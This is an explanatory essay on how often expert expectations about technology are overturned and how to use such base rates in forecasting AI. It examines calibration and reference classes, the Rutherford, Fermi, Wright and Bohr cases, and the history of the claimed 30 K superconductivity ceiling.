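# How often expert expectations about technology are overturned, and how to use that rate in forecasting AI

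## What it means for an expectation to be overturned

Before 1986, many physicists thought superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, was impossible above about 30 kelvin (about −243 °C). By 1987, researchers had a copper-oxide ceramic that superconducted at 93 kelvin (Cartwright, 2018, *Physics World*).

People who forecast technology, and AI in particular, have to decide how likely specialists are to be mistaken when they agree that something cannot work or will take decades. One vivid case is not enough to estimate this. Forecasters need to count comparable cases, including those in which the specialists were right, and they first need to agree on what qualifies as a case.

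### Expectation, base rate, reference class, calibration

An *expectation* is a statement that people with relevant knowledge make, before the outcome, about what a technology can or will do. They hold it with some degree of confidence but usually don't put a number on it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of old forecasting exercises, lists unquantified confidence among the reasons why so little can be learned from them. An expectation is *overturned* when something happens that the relevant experts had given a low probability, or had called impossible or far off. Events that they had rated at 40%, or had no opinion on, do not count.

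A *base rate* is how often a kind of event happens in a defined set of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new novel. He has information about the single case, such as the author, style and plot, and base-rate data on how novels sell in general. People tend to give base-rate data too little weight even when they have it.

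Choosing a reference class takes judgement. The publisher could compare the book with others by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A wide class provides many cases but groups dissimilar ones, while a narrow class allows a closer comparison but may include no outcome as extreme as the one that will occur. Some questions seem too unusual to fit any class. For these, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets, because the development costs of unrelated products are hard to compare directly. Forecasters can similarly compare different technologies by measuring how far outcomes differed from what experts expected, in years or in multiples.

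A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.8 to many statements. The person is calibrated if 80% of the statements prove true, overconfident if 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. Calibration doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. Someone who answers every question with the base rate will be very well calibrated but will never distinguish one case from another.

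### Misses, unsought discoveries and jumps

A missed forecast, a discovery nobody was looking for and a jump in a performance record can each happen without the other two, though writers on expert error often treat them as the same event.

At the World Economic Forum in 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved in two years. *Bad Tech Predictions*, a University of Notre Dame list of failed forecasts, includes the remark. The forecast was wrong because spam persisted, not because of a discovery or a sudden leap in any measure of performance.

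In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity without looking for it. He was astonished to find that mercury lost all its electrical resistance at 4.2 kelvin. Scientific American's *Surprises in physics* reports that physicists had disagreed about how matter behaves near absolute zero, so the result did not contradict a shared forecast. There was also no earlier series of superconducting temperatures for it to exceed.

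A *discontinuity* is a single advance that puts a performance measure years ahead of its earlier trend. Its size is how many years sooner the advance came than it would have at the old rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of such cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a made-up example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

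By this measure, the Eiffel Tower of 1889 was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record structure height. Yet its height surprised nobody who had seen the plans, and its engineers built it from iron, a material they already understood. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, by one way of drawing that trend, but it had stood in plain view in a London shipyard for years. A discontinuity is a distance from a trend line that an analyst has extended, and people at the time may know things that the line leaves out. An unexpected discovery can also leave a trend without a discontinuity. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, which penicillin treats.

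The superconducting ceramics discovered in 1986 and 1987 combined a missed forecast with a jump. IBM physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first of them through a search they had begun in 1983, according to the American Physical Society (APS).

Each kind of event needs its own denominator. Misses are counted per forecast, unsought discoveries per year of research or perhaps per experiment, and jumps per trend or per new record in a trend. Even a carefully measured rate of jumps in performance is therefore not the chance that an expert's forecast will fail.

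### One miss and thirty misses

If a forecaster gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that does not by itself discredit the judgement, as Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, because the forecaster allowed a 0.3 chance of its being false. But if the same person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with those judgements.

The same point applies to intervals for quantities. A 98% interval is a range that the forecaster believes has a 98% chance of containing the true value, with a 1% chance that the value lies below it and a 1% chance that it lies above. Out of 100 well-made intervals of this kind for separate quantities, about 2 should miss the true value. The share that actually miss is the *surprise index*, which for a perfectly calibrated person is 2% in the long run.

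A forecaster who gives 98% intervals should expect about 2 misses in 100, though the number will vary by chance. If the intervals miss independently of one another, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have no misses in about 13% of such sets and five or more in about 5% of them. Chance does not explain 30 misses, which is close to what experiments on untrained people were finding in the 1970s. Kahneman and Tversky remarked that moving an event's probability from 0.02 to 0.30 changes it from very unlikely to fairly probable, which is why advice to "widen your intervals a bit" does so little.

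The arithmetic assumes that forecast errors are independent, and in technology they often aren't. Experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and a war, a depression or one discovery in basic physics could cause the outcomes of thirty related forecasts to fall outside their predicted ranges. Thirty misses with a single cause are weaker evidence of bad calibration than thirty with separate causes, though they may show that the forecasters shared an unexamined assumption.

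A single surprise can still be useful evidence. Suppose a careful forecaster's intervals miss 2% of the time and a careless forecaster's miss 30% of the time. If we draw one interval at random from one of them, without knowing which, a miss favours the careless forecaster by 15 to 1. But people rarely choose examples at random. The superconductivity ceiling, for instance, is famous because it was exceeded. If an investigator checks all 100 of a forecaster's intervals and finds only one miss, that result strongly suggests the forecaster is the careful one.

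A single counterexample overturns a flat claim that something is impossible. Whether an expectation was overturned therefore depends in large part on whether experts at the time had said "never", had said "we know of no way", or had merely left the possibility out of their plans.

### The missing denominator

Popular collections of expert blunders can't show how often experts are wrong, because they leave out the statements that came true. *The Experts Speak*, published by Penguin Random House, contains a couple of thousand examples. Victor Navasky, one of its two compilers, gathered some of his material by asking the public for cases of failed expertise, but not for expert statements that had come true. Nader relayed the request to newspaper readers in *Navasky's Satire*, with submissions to go to an "Institute of Expertology" in New York.

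The book lists two thousand errors but not the number of expert statements they came from, so no one can calculate an error rate from it. Experts would be wrong half the time if there were 4,000 statements, but only once in a thousand if there were two million. Further volumes of errors would not help, because the total would still be missing.

The article on surprises in physics is a more careful list, with 19 entries between 1900 and 1998, or about one every five years. That rate describes how often physics as a whole produces a celebrated surprise, in one writer's selection. Estimating the chance that a particular expectation will be overturned would also require counting the expectations that held. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson decades before they detected it, for example, and the article mentions it only to explain why such a great achievement is not on the list. Memory can be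 selective in a similar way. Kahneman and Tversky warned that an expert judging how predictable a field is may mostly recall its surprises and the occasions when a strong first impression proved right.

The rate also depends on which expectations people choose to include in the denominator. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts on politics and world affairs made overconfident predictions. Econlib (2005), an economics site, accepted this result for controversial questions but denied that it shows overconfidence about a field's core findings. That seems right, so a rate measured on disputed questions should be applied only to disputed questions. Trick questions create a similar problem in laboratory tests. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that people cannot appear well calibrated on a test that relies on a few items most people get wrong. AI Impacts looked mainly at technologies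 where it seemed likely to find a jump, so it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

### Why disappointments belong in the count

Progress is an *upward surprise* if it comes sooner or goes further than expected, and a *downward surprise* if it comes later or falls short. Most stories people tell about expert error are about upward surprises, such as a machine that flies after a professor confidently said it wouldn't. Disappointments leave less of a record because a technology that fails to arrive has no invention date or inventor.

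The superconductivity case includes an error of pessimism and an error of optimism, and anyone who records one should also record the other. Superconducting temperatures rose far above the supposed ceiling, and *Time* magazine announced a "superconductivity revolution". Thirty years later, Cartwright writes, cables and some other devices had come into use, but the field had not exploded with applications.

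Downward surprises also have a well-documented source, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. People estimate how long a project will take by looking at its parts and ignore how long similar projects took. A building finishes on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial. *What we got wrong*, by the European Union Institute for Security Studies, examines only downward surprises, meaning developments that its forecasters expected but that did not happen. It leaves out events they missed, such as the Arab Spring.

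Counting errors in only one direction distorts the final forecast. Suppose that, of 100 dated expectations, 8 came true much earlier than predicted and 20 much later (the numbers are invented). A forecaster who counts only the 8 will move every estimate earlier. Counting all 28 would instead lead the forecaster to widen the range on both sides, and further on the late side.

### From a recorded expectation to an adjusted forecast

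Getting from old predictions to a usable number takes several steps, and a mistake early on carries through to the end.

1. Establish what the experts expected, from documents that predate the outcome, with the date and whatever they wrote about their confidence.
2. Judge what the expectation rested on. Arthur C. Clarke, in a passage that appears in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, separated two sorts of failure. When the astronomer Simon Newcomb "proved" that human flight was impossible, the basic facts of aeronautics were already available. When the philosopher Auguste Comte ruled out definite knowledge of the stars, the vital facts were still undiscovered, and nobody could have imagined the spectroscope.
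3. Choose the reference class and count every case in it: hits, upward surprises and downward surprises. Count jumps in performance records separately.
4. Turn the count into a probability, allowing for small numbers and for how long each expectation stood exposed to failure.
5. Adjust the forecast at hand towards that rate.

For the last step Kahneman and Tversky supply a worked procedure. The expert picks a reference class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the class average by a matching amount. Say that a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, that books of its kind average 4,000, and that he can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. An index of his predictive accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is

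4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A forecaster with no predictive skill should answer 4,000. Skill justifies a smaller adjustment to the range than to the estimate. Under standard statistical assumptions, the interval for a single case is as wide as the interval for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is 0.92, so the forecaster should narrow the class's range by only 8%.

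Kahneman and Tversky presented this as a suggestion for better practice, which nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also noted that the approach fails when a reference class has few cases, because estimates of its extremes are then unreliable. Those are the estimates that matter to a forecaster worried about overturned expectations.

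## Finding out what the experts really expected

Writers who want to show that experts misjudge technology often use the same three cases. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Events refuted all three doubts within ten years.

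The philosopher Toby Ord uses the three cases in *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, had used them earlier in an essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Michael Aird replied to both in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). He agreed with most of their conclusions but thought both writers had made the cases sound clearer than they were. The older documents support him on several points and add some further complications.

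### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Most accounts place the remark in a speech that Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, gave to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* places it in an interview. The wording also varies in ways that change what he predicted.

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, quotes a version in which Rutherford says that anyone who claims we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. That claim was true when he made it in 1933. Two days later, *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), a short cable in New Zealand's Evening Star, left out the limit to present means and knowledge and reported that experiments had proved the hopes of using atomic energy to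 be moonshine.

According to a 1939 biography, Rutherford went further, saying that scientists could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". A footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) gives both this passage and a summary from the journal *Nature*, which called expectations of atomic power "the merest moonshine". An investigator with only the first wording has no forecast to score. The biography's wording is a forecast, but it has no deadline and no probability beyond "not likely".

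Rutherford had good reason for doubt. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing accelerated protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy. But Badash and colleagues report that only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. At that rate, accelerating the protons through even 20,000 volts would use more than 100,000 times the energy the splits released.

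It is less clear how firmly Rutherford held the view. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the nation's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether this was idle talk or a real intuition. In January 1936 he said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. Ord mentions a suggestion that Rutherford was deliberately hiding a potential weapon. If so, the case is much weaker evidence about experts' judgement than about what they say in public.

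Physicists were divided over Rutherford's claim. The Associated Press found three American scientists who agreed with him, among them Isidor Rabi of Columbia University. But Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, thought the difficulty was "purely a matter of marksmanship". The Russian theorist Lev Landau said in 1934 that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would solve the problem. A careful record would therefore list Rutherford's statement as a prominent expert's denial on a question that his colleagues disputed.

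### Szilard's idea and its timing

Ord writes that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning". The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* also dates the idea to 12 September 1933. Szilard's own account, recorded about 1960, gives no exact day. He remembered reading a newspaper report of the speech and thinking about it as he walked through London. As he crossed the street at a traffic light, it occurred to him that if an element could absorb one neutron, split and emit two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

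According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard first visited Rutherford's laboratory with a scheme based on charged particles, which annoyed Rutherford, and thought of neutrons only afterwards. If that order is right, the idea can hardly have come the next morning. Ord concedes in a footnote that historians dispute the timing and how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved.

Szilard had identified a condition that some element might meet, but he did not know which element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium. He filed patents from 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After experiments on indium also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. That month, two chemists in Berlin obtained the result that would make his idea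 work.

The "next morning" story treats Rutherford's forecast as having failed when someone else had an idea. The first working chain reaction came on 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after the forecast. That still overturns "not likely ever", but it doesn't show an expert denying something that was one day away.

Aird added that Rutherford's remark had provoked Szilard, so the prediction contributed to its own failure, which made that failure less surprising. A commenter replied that this made the case stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would lead to such an important idea. Both put a lot of weight on Szilard, but the discovery that made a chain reaction possible came from people working on a different problem.

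### The discovery of fission

In the mid-1930s Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. Uranium, the heaviest element then known, gave off several kinds of radiation that seemed to come from new, heavier elements. By 1938 chemists in Berlin and Paris had tried to identify as many as sixteen sources of this radioactivity. They assigned ten to elements beyond uranium and some of the others to radium.

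In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann tried to isolate the supposed radium. The standard method was to add barium, which behaves much like radium, carry both out of solution together and separate them by repeated crystallisation. In December 1938 they found that the radioactivity stayed with the barium. As chemists they trusted the result, but barium has little more than half the mass of uranium, and nothing in nuclear physics had led them to expect such a light product. They allowed that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

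Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden. At Christmas she showed a letter to her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, and they worked out an explanation. They used an existing model in which the nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron adds energy and can stretch the drop. The positive charges at the two ends repel each other, and if the repulsion overcomes the surface tension, the drop breaks at its narrow neck. A rough calculation from the loss of mass gave an energy of about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few million for ordinary radioactive decay. This matched an equally rough figure for the energy of the flying fragments.

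On 3 January 1939, Frisch told Niels Bohr that uranium nuclei could split, and Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" On 13 January Frisch detected the large electrical pulses that the fragments should produce, and by the end of the month several American laboratories had detected them too.

Theorists thus took about ten days to absorb a result that had surprised the whole field. Badash and colleagues point out that physicists already knew the masses of nuclei well enough to see that splitting a heavy one would release energy, yet nobody seems to have speculated about it. They did not know that uranium splits and had no reason to look for it. When Robert Oppenheimer first heard the news, he "proved" with an argument about energy barriers that fission was impossible. He saw the pulses a few hours later and within minutes was talking about power and bombs. An investigator who recorded every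 statement would have to count his denial as a miss, although he gave it up almost at once.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Early in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility that splitting uranium releases neutrons, since a chain reaction and a bomb might follow. Rabi told Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, he said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and a chain reaction. Asked to put a number on it, he said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

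Ord's main text mentions only the "remote possibility" and the reactor that Fermi was running less than four years later. The 10% figure is in a footnote. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the figure in the story itself.

Knowing that Fermi's forecast was 10% changes the case, because one event that happens after such a forecast is weak evidence about his judgement. Aird notes that we would need a fair sample of his other predictions. Fermi also took the question seriously. He had thought of the neutrons independently and set up an experiment to look for them. By April, experiments in Paris and New York had found that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons on average (the correct value is about 2.5). This settled the first part of his doubt within months.

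The evidence is also limited because the conversation comes from Szilard's memory, recorded some twenty years later, and he and Fermi had disagreed about secrecy. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, so Fermi may have believed the chance was higher than 10%.

One of Aird's readers replied that Fermi's 10% estimate hardly makes the forecast any better, because people who hear "remote" act on what they think it means. A correct estimate that leaves them with a false impression does the same harm as a wrong one. If a listener takes "remote" to mean 1%, they will put the odds against a chain reaction at 99 to 1, eleven times Fermi's own odds of 9 to 1.

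The reply is right about how far to trust verbal forecasts, but ambiguous wording and bad judgement need different remedies. Asking an expert for a number removes much of the ambiguity in "remote", but it doesn't correct bad judgement and may make a bad estimate look precise. In a count of misses, the Fermi case belongs with other 10% forecasts, not with flat statements that something is impossible.

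### Wright's fifty years

The third case comes from a speech Wilbur Wright gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. He said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years", and that two years later the two of them were flying.

As far as the account shows, nobody wrote the prediction down in 1901. Wright told the story seven years later, when he was famous and the contrast made him look good. Aird lists some possibilities besides a sincere forecast. Wright may have invented the remark, misremembered it in a way that made a better story, or been venting his frustration after a bad day. The brothers kept working on the problem, which fits venting better than a settled belief that they would fail.

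Aird only speculated and found nothing false in the story, as a commenter complained. But anyone who counts the remark as a forecast has to show that it was one, and a recollection of a private comment doesn't show that. Published denials would be better evidence. Ord calls the list of eminent scientists who rejected powered flight "staggering" but names none of them. Yudkowsky links to a list of unsourced quotations. Aird looked up the first and the last. The first seemed genuine, but for the last he found only other pages repeating it.

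### How much the cases prove

Ord concludes that a confident denial by eminent scientists is a reason to doubt a technology, but that their record is too poor to bet lives on. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He expects that no sign will convince everybody that AGI is near, because people outside the leading projects, and sometimes those inside them, keep feeling that an invention is decades away until it exists.

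An expert's denial that a technology is near is informative only if experts make such denials more often when the technology is far off than when it is near. If they say "fifty years" about as readily two years before an invention as forty years before it, hearing them say it should barely change anyone's estimate. The three cases show that experts have sometimes wrongly denied that a technology was near, but not how often they have correctly denied it.

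Aird's objection to the sample follows from this. Ord and Yudkowsky were probably looking for failures, or remembered the ones that suited their point, and someone who looks for failures will find a few whatever the true rate is. Suppose experts have made 1,000 forecasts about technology (an invented number) and were right 99% of the time. There would still be about ten misses, and a reader could pick four. The reader could also pick four if experts were right only 1% of the time, so finding four hardly favours either hypothesis. If someone drew four forecasts at random and all four were misses, the evidence would favour 1% accuracy over 99% by nearly 100 million to 1.

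Another reader worried about the opposite bias. An investigator who tries hard enough can excuse almost any failed prediction as casual, private or badly reported, and the average twentieth-century prediction is no better documented than these three. The remedy is to apply the same tests to the forecasts that came true.

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, argued that hand-picked cases can still be useful if they come from a small enough set. If there are only 100 important technologies, and two of them, nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, took almost the whole world by surprise, then the next one has at least a 2% chance of doing the same.

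If two technologies on a list of 100 were surprises, then at least 2% of the list were, however anyone came to notice them, because checking the other 98 can only raise the number. But this minimum depends on how long the list is, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way of judging which technologies were important. With the same two surprises on a list of 500, the minimum would be 0.4%. People may also think of nuclear weapons and flight as important partly because they were so startling, in which case the list is biased toward surprises.

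An investigator counting overturned expert expectations must also check that both cases surprised experts. Hiroshima astonished the public because the American government had kept the bomb secret, even from Harry Truman while he was vice-president, but physicists had known since early 1939 that such a weapon might be possible. (How far the bomb exceeded the earlier trend in explosive power belongs in a different count.) If only one case qualifies, the minimum falls to 1%.

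If the list is right, at least 2% of the technologies on it were surprises, but that figure is only a rough estimate of the chance that the next technology will be one. A process with a true rate of 0.5% would still produce two or more surprises in 100 technologies about 9% of the time.

The largest difficulty is that the list contains only technologies that arrived, so it leaves out every idea that experts dismissed and that never appeared. Kokotajlo's figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often dismissed ideas arrive anyway, which is what someone who has just heard an expert dismiss an idea wants to know.

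### A checklist, applied to Bohr

Before counting a reported expectation, an investigator can ask:

1. What is the earliest full wording, and do other versions differ from it?
2. Who said it, when and to whom, and did anyone record it before the outcome?
3. What exactly did the speaker rule out, by what date and with what probability?
4. Do private remarks, motives or later actions suggest that the speaker believed something else?
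5. What did other specialists say at the time?

Niels Bohr is a better case than any of the famous three. Badash and colleagues quote his January 1936 address to the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, so the wording is dated and public. Discussing the practical use of nuclear energy, he said that the more knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He gave no probability or date, and he did not say "never". There is no sign that he was hiding anything, and his outburst on hearing Frisch's explanation suggests real surprise. But other specialists disagreed. A month before Bohr's address, Frédéric Joliot-Curie had predicted at the Nobel ceremonies that scientists would achieve explosive nuclear chain reactions.

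Hahn and Strassmann made their discovery less than three years after Bohr's address, and Fermi's reactor ran less than seven years after the address. The case can count as an upward surprise because Bohr had called the goal remote, though physicists were still disputing the question.

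## Testing a claimed physical limit: superconductivity

The physicists who put a ceiling of about 30 kelvin (K) on superconductivity had equations, whereas Bohr gave no calculation to support his pessimism about nuclear energy. An investigator can therefore trace where the superconductivity limit came from.

A claimed limit of this kind rests on a theory, assumptions that make the theory usable, and typical values entered into the resulting formula. Correcting a wrong value changes the calculated limit but may leave the theory intact, whereas if an assumption is wrong, the limit may not exist at all.

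### Why some metals lose their resistance

Electrons carry current through a metal, and scattering off obstacles such as impurities and vibrating atoms causes resistance. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how a cold metal can lose its resistance. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms of the crystal slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and return slowly, so the spot stays slightly positive after the electron has gone and attracts another electron. Below a critical temperature, Tc, this weak attraction binds electrons into pairs. The pairs share a single quantum state and carry current together without resistance.

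In BCS theory, named after its inventors' initials, the attraction depends on vibrations of the crystal, whose smallest units are called *phonons*. Replacing the atoms with a heavier isotope, which vibrates more slowly, should therefore lower Tc. This happens in many metals, and *Understanding Novel Superconductors with ab-initio Calculations* (Boeri, 2019) counts it among the theory's first successes.

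In its simplest form the theory gives

Tc = 1.13 × θ × exp(−1/g),

where θ is a typical vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, g is the strength of the attraction, and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If θ is 300 K, an attraction of 0.2 gives a Tc of 2.3 K and an attraction of 0.3 gives 12 K. A small error in g therefore causes a large error in Tc.

This formula doesn't imply a 30 K limit. Leggett observes in his lecture notes, *Miscellaneous topics in BCS theory*, that for very large g it gives a transition temperature of 1.13 × θ, which could be close to room temperature. But the formula holds only for weak attraction, with g up to about 0.2 or 0.3 by Boeri's estimate, so it can't show whether the limit exists.

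### McMillan's formula

In 1968 William McMillan of Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, worked out what happens at stronger attraction. He used a fuller version of the theory, named after Gerasim Eliashberg, that includes the electrons' mutual repulsion and the delay in the crystal's response. He solved its equations with the vibrations of niobium and fitted a formula to the results:

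Tc = (θ / 1.45) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

- θ is the *Debye temperature*, roughly the frequency of the crystal's fastest vibrations, expressed in kelvin. Light atoms and stiff bonds make it high.
- λ (lambda) is the *coupling*, a pure number for how strongly the electrons and the vibrations affect each other.
- μ (mu) is the *Coulomb term*, the part of the electrons' electrical repulsion that still works against pairing. It is small, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, because the repulsion acts at once while the attraction lingers, so two electrons can benefit from the attraction without being close together at the same moment.
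- The numbers 1.45, 1.04 and 0.62 come from the fit.

With a Coulomb term of 0.1 and a coupling of 2, the numerator is 1.04 × 3 = 3.12 and the denominator is 2 − 0.1 × 2.24 = 1.776. Their ratio is 1.757. Dividing exp(−1.757) = 0.173 by 1.45 gives 0.119, so the critical temperature is about 12% of the Debye temperature.

With the same formula, coupling and Coulomb term, the calculated critical temperature rises from about 25 K to about 180 K when the Debye temperature rises from 212 K to 1,500 K. The lower Debye temperature lies between those of lead and niobium, and the higher one requires very light atoms.

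McMillan didn't simply assume a larger coupling because he found that, within a family of similar materials, λ rises only as the vibrations slow down. Electrons that respond strongly to displaced atoms also weaken the force that pulls the atoms back, an effect called *softening*. In his approximation, λ is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so quadrupling λ halves the frequency and therefore θ.

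The two effects change Tc in opposite directions. If we ignore the Coulomb term and round 1.04 to 1, Tc within a family varies as exp(−(1 + λ)/λ) / √λ, which is largest at λ = 2. The peak is broad, since Tc is 86% of its maximum at λ = 1 and 91% at λ = 4. With a Coulomb term of 0.1, the peak moves to about λ = 2.7.

This argument sets a maximum for each family of materials but not for superconductors in general. Zheng and Zheng (2020), in *Notes on superconducting hydrides*, a letter to *Physics Today*, point out that McMillan's paper never mentions 30 K as a maximum. He gave maximums of 9.2 K for materials like lead, 22 K for those like niobium, 28 K for niobium–tin alloys and 40 K for vanadium–silicon alloys, and he did not exclude higher values in other families. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* likewise attributes his limit to the materials he studied, not to a general rule about which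 crystals are stable. Anyone who quoted 30 K as a law of nature was applying a result about known metals to all possible ones.

### Errors that physicists found before 1986

Philip Allen and Robert Dynes examined the peak in 1975 in *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed*. They found McMillan's formula, with a slightly changed prefactor, highly accurate for known materials with couplings below 1.5 but wrong for large ones. When the coupling is very large, the full equations give

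Tc = 0.15 × √(λ × ω²),

where ω² is the average squared vibration frequency and the Coulomb term is 0.1. At fixed frequencies, four times the coupling would double Tc, with no maximum. Allen and Dynes concluded that, within the theory, the vibration frequencies do not limit Tc, and they called McMillan's limit at λ = 2 "spurious".

Softening still limits Tc. If λ is inversely proportional to the squared frequency, the product under the root is constant within a family, so Tc levels off instead of falling as it does in McMillan's formula. Each family still has a ceiling, but it is higher than the one McMillan's formula gives, and it is higher still for families with lighter atoms or a stronger electronic response.

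The other well-known argument for a limit came from Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson in 1972. Later writers give different figures for that limit. Boeri gives about 25 K, while Mikhail Sadovskii gives 10–30 K in *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature* (2021). Cohen later wrote with Moussa, in *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*, that the 1972 paper contained three separate arguments. One gave a limit of about 10 K, but Cohen and Anderson dismissed that argument in the same paper because it ignored how unevenly charge is spread inside a crystal.

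That argument concerned the *dielectric function*, which measures how much a material weakens the electric field of a charge inside it. A value of 5 cuts the field to a fifth, and a negative value reverses it. If a crystal can be stable only when the static value is positive, then the attraction between electrons can't be stronger than their full repulsion, and they can pair only because the delayed attraction outlasts the repulsion.

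Igor Mazin reconstructs the rest in *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), a memoir of the Moscow group in which he was a student. He sets attraction equal to full repulsion and looks for the most favourable vibration frequency. The highest Tc is then

E × exp(−4 − 3/λ),

where E is the energy scale of the repulsion, expressed as a temperature. With E at 50,000 K, a coupling of 1 gives 46 K and a coupling of 0.5 gives about 2 K. Here too the answer depends heavily on which coupling seems reasonable.

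But the stability condition was wrong. David Kirzhnits, a member of the Moscow group, showed in 1976 that stability rules out only values of the dielectric function between 0 and 1, so negative values are allowed. He and his co-workers later found negative values in many ordinary crystals. Dolgov and Maksimov also found them possible in their 1982 review, *Transition temperature of strong-coupling superconductors*.

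An investigator could therefore have taken the ceiling apart without knowing that anyone would ever break it.

| What a general ceiling near 30 K required | What physicists knew by 1982 |
|---|---|
| Only phonons can pair electrons | Phonons explained many metals, but nobody had excluded other mechanisms |
| McMillan's formula holds at very strong coupling | Allen and Dynes had shown that it doesn't |
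| A stable crystal has a positive dielectric function | Kirzhnits had shown that negative values are allowed |
| Debye temperatures stay at a few hundred kelvin | This described the best superconductors then known, and no law required it |

Many physicists kept believing in the limit anyway. Sadovskii writes that Cohen and Anderson's view became popular and that Anderson held it to the end of his life. Boeri, who calls the limit conceptually wrong, found people still citing it in 2019. Language may have contributed at first. Kirzhnits, Evgeny Maksimov and Daniel Khomskii had examined essentially the same argument two years before Cohen and Anderson, but an English translation appeared only three years later.

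The field was divided, even within the Moscow group. Its leader, Vitaly Ginzburg, had obtained money to search for high-temperature superconductors and was confident that researchers would find them. Mazin recalls that by the late 1970s most of the others were getting used to the idea that finding them was "just a sweet dream", even though they rejected the proof of a limit.

### The discoveries of 1986 and after

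In 1973 the record superconducting temperature was about 23 K, in a compound of niobium and germanium. Müller and Bednorz (1987), in *High-temperature superconductivity*, drew a straight line through the records from 1911 to 1973 that, when extended, reached 30 K in 1990. But progress stopped for more than a decade.

The two IBM physicists, Müller and Bednorz, became convinced that compounds of metals would yield no further gains and turned to oxides, which most of the field considered unpromising. Vishik and Pickett (2026), in an anniversary review in *Nature*, explain that many metal oxides are magnetic insulators and that researchers thought both oxygen and magnetism harmed superconductivity. Müller and Bednorz knew of exceptions, including one oxide with a Tc of 13 K. They chose nickel and copper oxides because the ions distort their surroundings, which suggested that electrons would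 couple strongly to vibrations.

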